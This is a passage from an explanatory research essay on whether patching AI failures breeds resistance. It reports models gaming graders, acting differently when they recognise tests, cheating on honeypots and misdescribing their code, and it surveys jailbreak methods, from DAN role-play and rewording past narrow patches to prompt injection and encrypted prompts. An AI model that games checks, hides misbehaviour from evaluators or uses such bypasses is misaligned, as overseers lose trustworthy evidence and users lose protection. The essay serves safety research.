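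The wider tests support this reading. Højmark and colleagues used 14 coding tests and three harmless choices of style, such as single or double quotation marks. They set the grader's supposed preference against those of users, OpenAI's leaders and European law. Over four checkpoints, o3 increasingly followed the grader's supposed preference, while its choices in conflicts that didn't involve the grader changed little. Those choices should have shifted too if later checkpoints were simply better at absorbing the documents. But the trend varied in strength, and the evidence was mixed on two of the four main coding tests.

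The main worry for patching is how a reward-seeking model would respond to further training. Penalising a fault might change only what the model predicts the grader will reward in that setting. The fault would then disappear from the test but could return wherever the model predicted a different grader, or none. Højmark and colleagues cite some early support from their previous work, in which training against deceptive behaviour generalised significantly worse when the model was more aware of its graders.

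They also measured models that other researchers had trained to reward-hack. For one of the style choices, the average shift towards the grader's preference rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, and from 2 to 15 points in Kimi K2.5. This is a good argument for fixing exploitable training tasks early, so that cheating earns no reward and developers don't have to train the learned behaviour out of the model later.

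### Models that recognise safety tests

A model can behave differently in a test only if it has some sign that it is being tested. OpenAI said in December 2026 that its newer models can often recognise a test and may then give the answers that evaluators expect, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026). Partly for this reason, the company doesn't rely on fixed tests alone. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) also describes monitoring during training and deployment, and audits that try to provoke bad behaviour.

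Anthropic looks for the same thing inside its models. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, collects the company's figures for how often a model internally treated an audit as a test and this affected a real choice. This happened in 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2 and in 32–36% for three earlier models. cheema complains, with some justification, that Anthropic does little to estimate how much this changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

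*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models behaved in OpenAI's safety tests with how they behaved when making similar decisions in real use. All six did worse in the tests, and the gap was largest for the models that most often misstated what the test was for. Telling an agent that it was in a test didn't significantly change its performance. Telling it what the test was measuring improved its performance a lot if the description was correct and worsened it a lot if the description was wrong.

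A model that misjudges what the evaluators want can therefore look less safe in a test than it is. This is still a problem when using the test to decide whether a patch worked, since the score partly measures how well the model guesses the test's purpose.

Claude Fable 5.2 seems to respond more strongly. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave it a *honeypot*, a task with a tempting way to cheat, and it cheated in 34% of attempts. When peralice added a line saying that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour, it cheated in 7%. The same line lowered Fable 5.1's rate only from 57% to 53%. The line also hinted at what the benchmark measured, which is the kind of information that mattered in Hsu and Arnesen's experiment, so the two results don't necessarily conflict.

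### Did patching cause this, or greater ability?

The best evidence suggests that models did not learn to recognise tests from safety training, so this is not a clear case of a fix breeding a new failure. In March 2026 OpenAI traced the behaviour through the training of o3 and found that it appeared before any safety training began. During a stretch of reinforcement learning aimed purely at ability, with no tasks about alignment, the share of safety tests in which the model wrote that it might be in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%. Longer reasoning doesn't explain the change either, because in one test of whether a model will falsify records, reasoning about oversight became much more common while the total amount of reasoning stayed about the same.

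Højmark and colleagues' result has the same origin, since their o3 checkpoints had no safety training. The likely cause in both cases is training on many different tasks, which, in the toy model described earlier, favours reasoning about reward. The trend extends beyond one company. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that within a few months Chinese models went from almost never recognising tests to recognising them nearly as often as American models.

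OpenAI also compared o3 at the end of that stretch with the released version, which had been through safety training. The comparison covered all reasoning about grading or oversight, a broader category than recognising a safety test.

| Test | Reasoning about grading or oversight | Misaligned actions |
|---|---|---|
| Admitting that a coding task is impossible | 62.1% before, 58.3% after | – |
| Not underperforming on purpose | 23.5% before, 54.5% after | 1.7% before, 10.8% after |
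| Not falsifying records | 54.9% before, 2.7% after | 95.2% before, 0.7% after |

On the first test, safety training hardly affected this reasoning. On the second, both the reasoning and the misconduct increased. OpenAI describes such cases as rare, and other changes between the two versions may have contributed to the increase.

The drop from 54.9% to 2.7% in the third row is harder to interpret than the drop in misconduct beside it. It may be a major success, but OpenAI can't yet tell whether the model now behaves well for good reasons or has only stopped writing down the bad ones. Penalising what a monitor catches can teach a model to avoid being caught.

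Even if greater ability starts the problem, patching may make it worse. OpenAI notes that developers turn bad behaviour they catch in deployment into new tests and train models to do better on them. If a model misbehaves only when it correctly concludes that nobody is watching, this process never catches the misbehaviour, which can then survive every round of training. That would be the kind of selection that produces resistance, but OpenAI raises it as a possibility and hasn't shown it happening.

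The evidence from recent models is mixed. Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, covers a report that the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. In peralice's own benchmark, Fable 5.2 hardly cheated on most tasks and cheated in about 10% of attempts overall. Claude Opus 5.5, the next best model, cheated in about 30%.

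When peralice read the remaining cases more closely, some that had looked like grader mistakes turned out to be real misbehaviour. Fable had described its solution using slightly different numbers from those in its code, and the difference materially affected what the code did. It also exploited weaknesses in the scoring of a programming task that wasn't a honeypot. After a couple of days of testing, peralice tentatively thinks that Fable 5.2 lies and exploits weak graders about as often as Opus 5.5 does, and that the large improvement is confined to the more recognisable traps.

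If that holds up, it is what enrichment would look like in a released model, with obvious cheating much rarer and subtle cheating about as common as before. It wouldn't show that patching was the cause, because Fable 5.2 is also more capable than its predecessors. To separate the effects of patching and capability, a developer could train one copy of a checkpoint against cheating and another for just as long on unrelated tasks, then compare how often each copy cheats in ways that neither the training nor the usual tests cover.

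## The record of jailbreaks against deployed models

Publicly released models face a larger and more varied group of attackers than models in a laboratory, including hobbyists, prize hunters, researchers and criminals. These attackers have left a public record since OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, but it is hard to interpret. A new kind of jailbreak may appear because a patch closed the old route, because new models can do things that older ones couldn't, or because new people have started trying. Only the first explanation supports the comparison with evolved resistance.

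### Role-play prompts and the first patches

In early 2023 a typical jailbreak was a few hundred words of English that anyone could paste into ChatGPT. In *Do Anything Now*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) collected 15,140 prompts shared between December 2022 and December 2023 across 14 sources, including Reddit forums, Discord servers and prompt-sharing websites. Of these, 1,405 were jailbreaks, which came from 803 user accounts. Most of the accounts (79%) shared only one jailbreak, but 28 kept refining theirs for more than 100 days.

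The researchers grouped the jailbreaks into 131 families by similar wording. About nine in ten families had fewer than nine members, and these circulated for 42 days on average. The 11 largest lasted between 68 and 280 days. In the oldest of these, the user asks ChatGPT to play "DAN", short for "do anything now", a character who doesn't have to follow OpenAI's rules. In another, the user claims that ChatGPT is in a special developer mode. In others, the user sets the request in a fictional world or asks for two answers, with one character contradicting the other.

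A prompt can circulate long after it stops working, so Shen and colleagues also tested prompts on three versions of GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. The table shows the share of attempts in which the model answered a forbidden question.

| GPT-3.5 version | No jailbreak | Large families, average | Large families, best prompt | Small families, average | Small families, best prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
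| March 2023 | 41.0% | 68.5% | 99.8% | 64.4% | 100% |
| June 2023 | 41.3% | 67.1% | 99.7% | 61.4% | 100% |
| November 2023 | 41.6% | 10.3% | 47.7% | 16.2% | 86.7% |

The first column is high because the forbidden questions included requests for legal and financial advice, which the model often answered anyway. When asked about illegal activity, the March version answered 5% of the questions without a jailbreak and an average of 52% with one.

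The model's behaviour changed between June and November, and Shen and colleagues suspect that OpenAI added a safeguard without announcing it. The model answered plain forbidden questions as often as before, but it was much less likely to answer the same questions inside a well-known jailbreak. It refused even to add 1 and 1 when the sum came inside one of these prompts. The safeguard therefore seems to have been narrow, responding mostly to the jailbreak text and not to the request it contained.

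It was also easy to get around. Changing 10% of the words in the most effective prompts raised the best success rate from 47.7% to 85.7%. Across all the large families, rewording raised the average from 10.3% to between 27% and 39%, depending on the method, and usually took fewer than ten attempts per prompt. Some of that gain may come from the extra attempts. Still, the pattern closely resembles Yudkowsky's nearest unblocked strategy, except that people do the searching.

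The small families also fared better than the large ones in November, though they had done slightly worse in March. Three of their prompts still worked more than 80% of the time. A developer is more likely to find and patch a popular prompt than an obscure one, so the surviving prompts were disproportionately ones few people knew about. Far fewer prompts worked after the patch, but those that did were harder to find, which looks like a mild case of enrichment.

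Patches may also have influenced how people wrote new jailbreaks. The average length of a jailbreak peaked in June, September and November 2023, the months when OpenAI updated ChatGPT. However, the updates brought new abilities as well as stronger safeguards, and longer prompts weren't significantly more successful.

Other changes had more to do with the attackers. From September 2023, over three quarters of new jailbreaks appeared on prompt-sharing websites instead of Reddit or Discord. The two newest large families appeared only on FlowGPT, one of these sites. This suggests that different people were writing jailbreaks for a different audience, so patches aren't needed to explain the shift.

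### Slow drift and sudden jumps

If jailbreaks change only gradually, developers can keep up by updating their defences. *JailbreaksOverTime* tested this with a detector trained on jailbreaks from the first month of its 2023 data. The detector missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later. That is a large relative increase, but the detector still caught more than 94% of jailbreaks without any updates.

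Retraining the detector every week on its own verdicts, with no further human labelling, reduced the share of jailbreaks it missed from 4% to 0.3%. Both figures are for a detector set to wrongly flag no more than one harmless prompt in a thousand. This works because most new jailbreaks resemble older ones, which the detector already labels correctly. The test assumed that attackers didn't know about the detector and so weren't trying to evade it.

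Self-training fails when an entirely new kind of jailbreak appears. Some of the earliest came from researchers who wrote programs to search for jailbreaks automatically, and these programs often produced text that looked nothing like a role-play prompt. A separate monitor was better at catching these jailbreaks. It tried each suspicious prompt with other harmful questions to see whether the prompt got the model to answer those too.

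A patch is unlikely to have pushed researchers towards automated search, because when they began publishing such methods in 2023, copied role-play prompts still worked about two thirds of the time on the June version of GPT-3.5. The more likely explanation is that people with different skills had joined in and wanted a method that could test many models with little effort.

### Old attacks on newer models

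Rerunning the same attacks on successive models shows how long they keep working. *JailMeter* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 published methods on 12 models from Meta's Llama and OpenAI's GPT series. The methods included hand-written prompts, automated search and conversations over several turns. The attacks generally succeeded less often on newer models, especially within the same series.

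Developers had plenty of time to learn about these methods, so the fall shows that known attacks become less effective. The same fall could occur even if every new model had as many weaknesses as the last, but ones that the 11 methods didn't test.

Some of the attacks may also have been weaker from the start than their inventors reported. When Huang and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the model fully answered the original question, several methods did much worse than in their original papers, because these methods rewrote the harmful request so heavily that its meaning changed.

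*For Research Purpose Only* (2026) covers a shorter period, from May to November 2026. It introduced a new attack, which the researchers tested on the leading models of May and disclosed to developers. They then tried it on the newer GPT-5.6 Sol, where it was much less effective but still worked some of the time. The older attacks they used for comparison either failed or hit a filter before reaching the model. Comparing the new attack's results across models is useful because developers had been warned about it, though GPT-5.6 Sol differs from the earlier models in many other ways.

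### Attacks that needed new abilities

Some jailbreaks couldn't have existed in 2022 because they depend on abilities that early chatbots lacked. Hiding an instruction in an email, for example, only works on a model that reads email. *Encrypted Prompts Bypass AI Safety Guardrails in Grok and Gemini* (Townsend, August 2026) describes another such attack, which keeps its instructions encrypted until they are inside an environment where the model can run code.

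More capable models can be easier to attack because they follow instructions better, as Google DeepMind saw with Gemini. Huang and colleagues likewise found that small models sometimes resisted complicated jailbreaks because they couldn't follow them. A model can also become more capable than the safeguards around it. If it can process a language or code that its monitor can't, an attacker can use that language or code to hide requests from the monitor.

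From March 8 to April 6, 2025, the security company Gray Swan AI ran a public competition with the UK AI Security Institute to test models that could use tools. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to get 22 models to break their rules in 44 simulated jobs, such as shopping for a user or handling medical records. Prizes totalled $171,800. Over 62,000 attempts succeeded, or about 3.4%, and the participants got every model to break every kind of rule they targeted.

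Prompt injections succeeded in 27.1% of sessions, compared with 5.7% for attacks typed directly into the chat. Developers had been patching the chat for longer, which may partly explain the gap. But even if no one had patched the chat, attackers could have used prompt injections as soon as developers gave models access to outside material such as web pages. Another common trick in the competition was to insert text that imitated the model's own reasoning, which makes most sense against models that reason in writing before they answer.

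The organisers then chose 4,700 of the best attacks and replayed them on 19 models. With a single try, the attacks succeeded in 20–60% of the scenarios, depending on the model. With ten tries, they succeeded against most models in nearly all scenarios. The attacks also worked on two models that hadn't been in the competition, and models from the same developer tended to have the same weaknesses. An attack that appears soon after a model's release may therefore exploit a weakness inherited from its predecessor.

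### Are smarter models harder to break?

Success rates for old attacks might fall simply because newer models are better at recognizing when someone is trying to trick them, in which case the record would contain little evidence about patching. The competition provides a rough test of this explanation. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) compares models' resistance to the competition's attacks with their scores on GPQA, a difficult science test. It finds an R² of 0.097, meaning that GPQA scores account for only about 10% of the variation in resistance.

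More capable models did slightly better against the attacks. The R² of 0.097 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.31, but with only about 19 models, the true correlation could be zero or fairly strong. The organisers also kept only attacks that had already worked on at least one model.

Xander Davies, who leads the institute's red team, nevertheless thinks that most of the progress has come from deliberate investment by developers. In his talk *State of Jailbreaks* (2025), he contrasted the small improvement that accompanies greater capability with a much larger one that the team had seen in its own testing.

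### Ten minutes and seven hours

By December 2025 the institute had found a universal jailbreak in every system whose safeguards it had tested. The jailbroken answers were nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model with no safeguards.

Jailbreaks became harder to find in some cases. Experts at the UK AI Security Institute tried to jailbreak two leading systems, released six months apart in 2024 and 2025, with requests about biological weapons. The first took ten minutes because a publicly known method worked. The second took more than seven hours, about 40 times as long, and they had to invent a new method. The institute expects a novice would need far longer.

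The contrast is consistent with successful patching. Somebody had closed the public route, and the remaining one was much harder to find. But two systems are too few to establish a trend, and the institute doesn't identify them. If they came from different developers, some of the difference may reflect how much each company spent on safety rather than what changed over six months. Davies reports that in the same period, one developer's latest model could take five hours to break and another's only 30 minutes.

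Protection also varied within a single model. One model took about five hours to break for the biological requests its developer had concentrated on, but about ten minutes for other harmful requests. A developer can therefore truthfully report strong safeguards in one area while its model remains easy to jailbreak in another. According to the institute, some developers add monitors that cover only one type of misuse, and a subject with few innocent uses is easier to block without annoying ordinary users.

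Models whose weights anyone can download are much easier to break. Attackers can cheaply train them to stop refusing, and the developer can't patch a copy someone has already downloaded.

Davies calls time "a pretty rough metric". A lucky guess could greatly shorten a seven-hour job, and an hour of a red team's work accomplishes more now than it did two years ago because the team has better tools. The team's attacks have become more sophisticated each time defenders have improved, so the increase in hours may understate how much harder the second system was to break. But those tools also become cheaper and may eventually reach people with worse intentions.

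### What changed in 2026

The UK AI Security Institute has since automated more of its work. In February 2026 it introduced Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes the red team sending a model thousands of automated prompts until its safeguards failed. CyberScoop's *Jailbreaks, sandboxes, and the limits of AI safeguards* discusses jailbreaks that attackers found on small open models and then used successfully on the most advanced ones.

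That year the institute took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, The Decoder reports. It worked on every malicious hacking request that OpenAI had supplied for the test. The earlier test took seven hours, but it covered a different subject. If hacking was among the poorly protected categories that took only ten minutes to jailbreak in 2025, the increase to six hours is evidence that strong safeguards had spread beyond biology. OpenAI updated the safeguards several times afterwards, but a configuration problem kept the institute from checking how well the final version worked.

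OpenAI searched more thoroughly before releasing GPT-5.6, using more than 700,000 GPU-hours (about 80 years on a single GPU) to look for universal jailbreaks automatically. OpenAI says it reproduces each reported jailbreak, mitigates it and tests again. Penligent's *GPT-5.6 SOL Jailbreaks and Agentic Cyber Risk* reports that the institute still found universal jailbreaks for hacking in every round of testing before the launch, some within hours.

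These rounds resemble the repeated loops in Go more than anything else in the public record, because the experts could adapt after each repair. The experts kept winning, but the public accounts don't say how long each round took, so we can't tell whether the work became harder, became easier or stayed the same.

A comparison of four models in July 2026 gives a more encouraging picture of the strongest defences. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) collected 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, mostly from papers, code repositories and online forums. They assembled 1,000 jailbreaks from these at random and another 500 with expert guidance, then ran the same jailbreaks on every model. They counted a jailbreak as universal if it worked on more than 75% of requests in at least one of five areas: chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons,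 explosive weapons, and hacking.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random ones | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert-guided ones | Estimated cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |

The last two costs are not market prices but statistical lower bounds, which depend on how many attacks the team tried without success. FAR.AI, the nonprofit that produced the comparison, also says in its summary, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), that the team held some attacks back.

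Timm and colleagues found no universal jailbreaks for GPT-5.5 in this test either, although the institute had found one in only six hours. The results are compatible because the test used only fixed attacks, not adaptive ones. Recombining public tricks no longer seems to be enough to break the best-defended models, but an expert who adapts can still succeed. Patching has displaced attacks here, while also making them harder.

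The other two models show that this progress isn't automatic. Attackers can choose the weakest model that meets their needs, so if one company patches its model, they may switch to a competitor's. That would be displacement too, and measuring only the patched model would miss it.

The leaderboard also includes two versions of Grok. Expert-guided attacks produced ten universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5. In the other four areas, Grok 4.5 had about as many as Grok 4.3 or more. The attacks were fixed, so attackers adapting to the new version can't explain this. Most likely, xAI, Grok's developer, improved its protection for biology and the improvement didn't carry over to the other areas. We can't tell whether the biology safeguards made anything else worse without a version of Grok 4.5 that lacks them.

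Timm and colleagues reworded the public jailbreaks they collected because they expected developers to have patched the exact originals. They write that the underlying mechanism carries over. Shen and colleagues had found much the same on GPT-3.5 in 2023. However, the best-defended models now stop many of the reworded versions too.

### Jailbreaks that nobody has seen

The public record contains only attacks that their finders chose to reveal or that someone else caught. Competition entrants get paid for revealing them and researchers publish them, but a criminal with a reliable jailbreak has good reason to keep it secret. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* argues that even people who want to report a jailbreak may struggle, because outside researchers lack effective channels.

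*Attackers are not burning their best jailbreaks (yet)* argues that some attackers may not be using their best methods at all. Using a jailbreak makes it easier for the developer to discover and patch, and the same jailbreak could be worth more next year because models keep getting more capable. The essay presents a simple model of this tradeoff.

Suppose that an attacker waits Δ months before using a jailbreak. Its half-life, *h*, is the time after which it has a 50% chance of still working. The value of misusing a model starts at 1 and rises by 1 each time AI capability doubles, which takes τ months. The expected value of waiting is then

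*U*(Δ) = 2^(−Δ/*h*) × (1 + Δ/τ)

The first factor is the chance that the jailbreak still works, and the second is what it is worth if it does. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best time to wait:

Δ* = *h*/ln 2 − τ

or no wait at all if this is negative. For τ, the essay uses 4.3 months, an estimate from METR, a nonprofit that measures how long a task AI systems can complete. Waiting then pays whenever the half-life is longer than about three months. With a half-life of 12 months, the attacker should wait 13 months. By then the jailbreak has only a 47% chance of working but is worth four times as much, so its expected value has nearly doubled.

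Of the 55 prompts that Shen and colleagues tested from the large families, about 71% had fallen below a 10% success rate by November 2023. Counting those prompts as dead and assuming a steady decline from March gives a half-life of between four and five months. The best wait would then be a little over two months and would add less than 10% to the expected value, which hardly justifies waiting. Those prompts were public, however, and a secret jailbreak should last longer. The essay cites an estimate that secret software flaws typically survive for about five years. With that half-life, the formula gives a best wait of almost seven years, so it probably shouldn't be applied to half-lives that long.

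The formula also assumes that an attacker can use a jailbreak only once. An attacker might instead use it quietly today and reuse it next year. If a few careful uses hardly raise the risk of discovery, the attacker has little reason to wait. Many attackers also have immediate goals and can't count on the value of misuse rising steadily for years. The argument is most convincing for well-funded groups that can wait, such as those that already stockpile software flaws.

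There is some direct evidence of secrecy, though not of waiting. Shen and colleagues found Discord users asking one another not to share prompts publicly, to avoid detection. One family of jailbreaks took 142 days to get from Discord to Reddit. People with more at stake may well be as careful as these hobbyists were in 2023.

The essay also suggests that skilled hackers may have little interest in jailbreaking a model that is worse at hacking than they are. Once models become useful to them, they may start jailbreaking them with much better attacks than the public has seen. In that case, the red teams and competitions of 2025 would have tested models against weaker attackers than those who came later.

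Either possibility would make safeguards look stronger than they are and distort the timing of the record. If attackers save jailbreaks for a more capable model, many could appear soon after its release. Someone looking only at the dates might conclude that the latest patches had caused them, or see the surge as a rebound. Running the same jailbreaks on the previous model would help, because an attack saved for a year should work there too. That check requires developers to keep old models and the safeguards used with them at the time.

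## A case report: the Claude Fable 5 patch of 2026

In June 2026 the US government forced Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, one of the most capable public AI models, offline because of a reported jailbreak. Anthropic patched its safeguards, brought the model back and kept adjusting the same filters over the following months. The company published an account of each step, so outsiders can follow this patch more closely than most. But they mostly have to rely on Anthropic's word, and the company had a strong commercial interest in the jailbreak looking minor.

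### From release to recall and back

Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, alongside Mythos 5 for trusted partners. Classifiers checked Fable 5's traffic for hacking, biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model's abilities into a competitor's model. When a classifier flagged a request, the older and less capable Claude Opus 4.8 answered it instead, and the user got a notice. Anthropic reported at launch that these "fallbacks" occurred in fewer than 5% of sessions.

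Before the launch, outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours in a bug bounty, which pays people for reporting faults, without finding a universal jailbreak. The UK AI Security Institute made some progress towards one in a brief first attempt. Anthropic wrote that it probably couldn't prevent universal jailbreaks completely, but hoped to make them slow and expensive enough to catch before anybody used them widely.

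Soon after the launch, a researcher known as Pliny the Liberator made the first public claim to have bypassed the safeguards, by using several AI agents together. Anthropic replied that the posted examples didn't prove a real jailbreak of its core safeguards, according to VPN Central's *Anthropic Disputes Claude Fable 5 Jailbreak Claims After Pliny Posts Alleged Bypass*.

A different finding caused the recall. Researchers at Amazon had found a way to get Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an exploit. After learning of their report, the government ordered Anthropic on the afternoon of June 12 to cut off access for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including the company's own employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. *US orders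 Anthropic to shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Stan, 2026) reports that this appears to be the first time the US government has forced a commercial AI product offline. The order used export controls, and Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes it as an escalation in how the United States applies them to AI.

Over the next two weeks, Anthropic reviewed the evidence with the government and Amazon, and trained a new classifier. The government allowed some American organisations to use Mythos 5 again on June 26 and lifted the controls on both models on June 30. Fable 5 returned the next day.

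### How serious was the jailbreak?

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the order gave no details of officials' concern and that they had offered only verbal evidence of a jailbreak. There is still a reasonable case for acting. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as better than all but the most skilled human experts at finding and exploiting software flaws. Fable 5 is the same model, so only its safeguards keep those abilities from the public. Once somebody had bypassed them, officials couldn't easily tell how much more the same method could unlock.

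Anthropic described the technique as essentially asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. The flaws found this way were minor and already known. Anthropic later found that many less capable models, including Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws. Every model it tested, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit demonstration. The company also argued that every safeguard in the industry has narrow jailbreaks, so recalling models over them would stop all new releases.

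The comparison with other models is good evidence that Amazon's researchers obtained little of value to an attacker. If a Chinese model can do the same work, barring foreigners from Fable 5 because of the technique protects very little. The comparison is weaker evidence about what the technique could have obtained, because the fact that weaker models can find easy flaws doesn't tell us whether the same request would have failed on code with flaws that only Mythos 5 can find. Anthropic asserts that the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos 5, but it doesn't describe a test on harder code in either of its two accounts.

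After the relaunch, Anthropic published a list of permitted and forbidden uses that also complicates its case slightly. It classed fixing simple flaws as benign, finding flaws that other models can find as low-risk, and developing exploits as a high-risk use that it wants to block. By these standards, most of what Amazon reported was harmless, but the one exploit demonstration came close to something the safeguards should have stopped.

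Before the recall, Infosecurity Magazine's *New Fable 5 Is a "Mythos-Class" LLM Available to All, Anthropic Announces* reported mixed feelings among cybersecurity experts, some of whom warned that the safeguards might not be enough. The government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation examined the safeguards from before and after the patch and, according to Anthropic, found both extraordinarily strong. If so, the recall wasn't a response to generally weak safeguards.

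### A scale for severity

Part of the problem was that developers and officials had no agreed way to rate the severity of jailbreaks. Mitchell (2026) reported in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* that Anthropic began drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, and published an early version at the start of July. The scale, Cyber Jailbreak Severity, runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below.

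Reviewers score a jailbreak on four things: how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many different offensive tasks it works on, how little effort it takes to turn into an attack, and how easily an attacker could obtain it. The total gives a provisional level, which reviewers may raise but not lower. They may raise it, for example, if the developer has no quick way to fix the weakness. A jailbreak that gives attackers nothing beyond existing tools is rated CJS-0 without further scoring.

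If Anthropic's account of the evidence is right, the Amazon technique would score zero on the company's own scale. That result is convenient for Anthropic, but the rule behind it is sensible, since a jailbreak does little harm if it gives attackers only what they already have.

The same rule makes the scale awkward for studying resistance. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbroken model that discovered it then, when no other tool could, would have scored highly, but one that finds it today scores zero because every scanner detects it. The number of severe jailbreaks could therefore fall as public tools improve, even if no patch worked. If an old trick works on a more capable new model, the number could also rise without a patch having failed. Researchers looking for a rebound would have to score every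 jailbreak against the same set of tools.

Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, reports that the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, took up the idea in November and proposed a system for rating jailbreaks modeled on CVSS, the standard scale for software flaws. Anthropic has also invited security researchers to submit possible hacking-related jailbreaks of Fable 5 for review.

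### The patch and the safety margin

The new classifier's success rate of over 99% applies to the technique as Amazon reported it. Anthropic says the answers that still get through aren't detailed enough to help an attacker. Anthropic gives no figure for reworded versions of the technique. Peng and colleagues found that patches often handle such versions less well.

The rise in blocked coding requests after the patch is unsurprising, because the technique was little more than a request to fix bugs, which programmers make all day. The role-play jailbreaks of 2023, by contrast, contained long, peculiar instructions that a safeguard could detect. A patch is likely to block more ordinary work when the attack it targets closely resembles that work.

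Anthropic was already deliberately blocking some probably innocent requests. It calls these requests the *safety margin*, and had made the margin much wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

An example with invented numbers shows what widening the margin does. Suppose a classifier gives each request a danger score. Harmless requests score 0 on average and harmful ones score 3, and the scores in each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The developer blocks every request that scores above a threshold. The table shows what happens to a million harmless requests and a thousand harmful ones.

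| Average score of harmful requests | Block everything above | Harmless requests blocked | Harmful requests missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 22,750 | 159 |
| 3 | 1 | 158,655 | 23 |
| 3 | 0 | 500,000 | 1 |
| 4 (better classifier) | 1.5 | 66,807 | 6 |

Lowering the line from 2 to 1 catches 136 more harmful requests and blocks about 136,000 more harmless ones, or 1,000 for each extra catch. Lowering it again to 0 catches only about 21 more and blocks roughly 16,000 harmless requests for each. A developer can therefore make a filter stricter almost without limit, but further tightening soon blocks many more harmless requests while catching few more harmful ones.

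The margin also helps against jailbreaks. Suppose an attacker's disguise lowers a harmful request's score by one point. Moving the line from 2 to 1 cuts the share of disguised requests that get through from half to 16%. But if the disguise lowers the score by three points, 84% get through even with the line at 1.

Anthropic similarly distinguishes minor jailbreaks, which reach only requests inside the margin, from narrow harmful ones, which unlock one specific dangerous behaviour, and from universal ones. It classifies all the Fable 5 jailbreaks reported by the end of June as minor.

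### Loosening the filters

The widest margin was in biology, where Fable 5 initially refused almost everything. Anthropic was worried partly because Mythos 5 had beaten specialised models at predicting how genetic changes affect the assembly of a virus's shell, without being trained for the task. The same skill can help with gene therapy or designing a dangerous virus. Many legitimate projects look alarming for similar reasons. Anthropic mentions the blood-pressure drug captopril, which scientists developed by isolating toxic components of snake venom.

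The August retraining cut biology fallbacks to a weaker model by about 85% in Anthropic's tests, so people could ask about their lab results or symptoms with far fewer interruptions. Professional researchers gained much less because requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker model. Anthropic doesn't report how many harmful requests each version of the classifier missed, so the 85% figure doesn't show whether the retraining reduced safety.

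Fable 5.1 followed on September 1, and its cybersecurity filters produced 60% fewer false positives, according to ITPro's *Anthropic says Claude Fable 5.1 ‘sets a new standard for coding’*. Anthropic widened the safety margin again because the model's hacking abilities had grown. With safeguards off, Fable 5.1 wrote a working exploit for an old version of Firefox in 98% of trials, compared with 88% for Mythos 5.

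A better classifier can both widen the margin and reduce false positives. In the table's last row, harmful requests score 4 on average instead of 3, which makes them easier to tell apart from harmless ones. Compared with the second row, the line is 2.5 points below the average harmful request instead of 2, and the classifier blocks 58% fewer harmless requests and misses fewer harmful ones.

Fable 5.1's classifier seems to be more precise than Fable 5's. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that it blocked significantly fewer purely defensive coding tasks. But Anthropic also changed the rules, so Fable 5.1 allows some requests that Fable 5 blocked deliberately. Anybody can now use it to search source code for vulnerabilities, though its filters still block such searches in compiled programs, the machine-readable form that attackers more often have to work with.

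The behaviour that Amazon's researchers got from Fable 5 was mostly finding flaws in source code. So Anthropic was offering most of it to everyone less than three months after the government forced the model offline over it. This supports the company's view that the finding was minor. It also means that a count of "safeguard failures" before and after September would use two different definitions of failure.

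### The November pause

On November 30 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models to let safety and security measures keep up with development (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Amodei still regards stopping AI development altogether as infeasible and undesirable, but wants to slow it enough to steer it safely (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*).

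This November decision to wait reversed the choice Anthropic had made with Fable 5. In August it had defended launching that model with a very broad biology filter, arguing that waiting for a more precise one would have delayed the launch by weeks or months.

The pause may have a simpler explanation than a failure of patching. A more capable model can do more damage when a harmful request gets through, so it needs a wider margin, and with the same classifier a wider margin blocks more harmless requests. At some point a developer does better to improve the classifier before releasing the model, even if no patch has ever bred a new failure.

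### Side effects, displacement or rebound?

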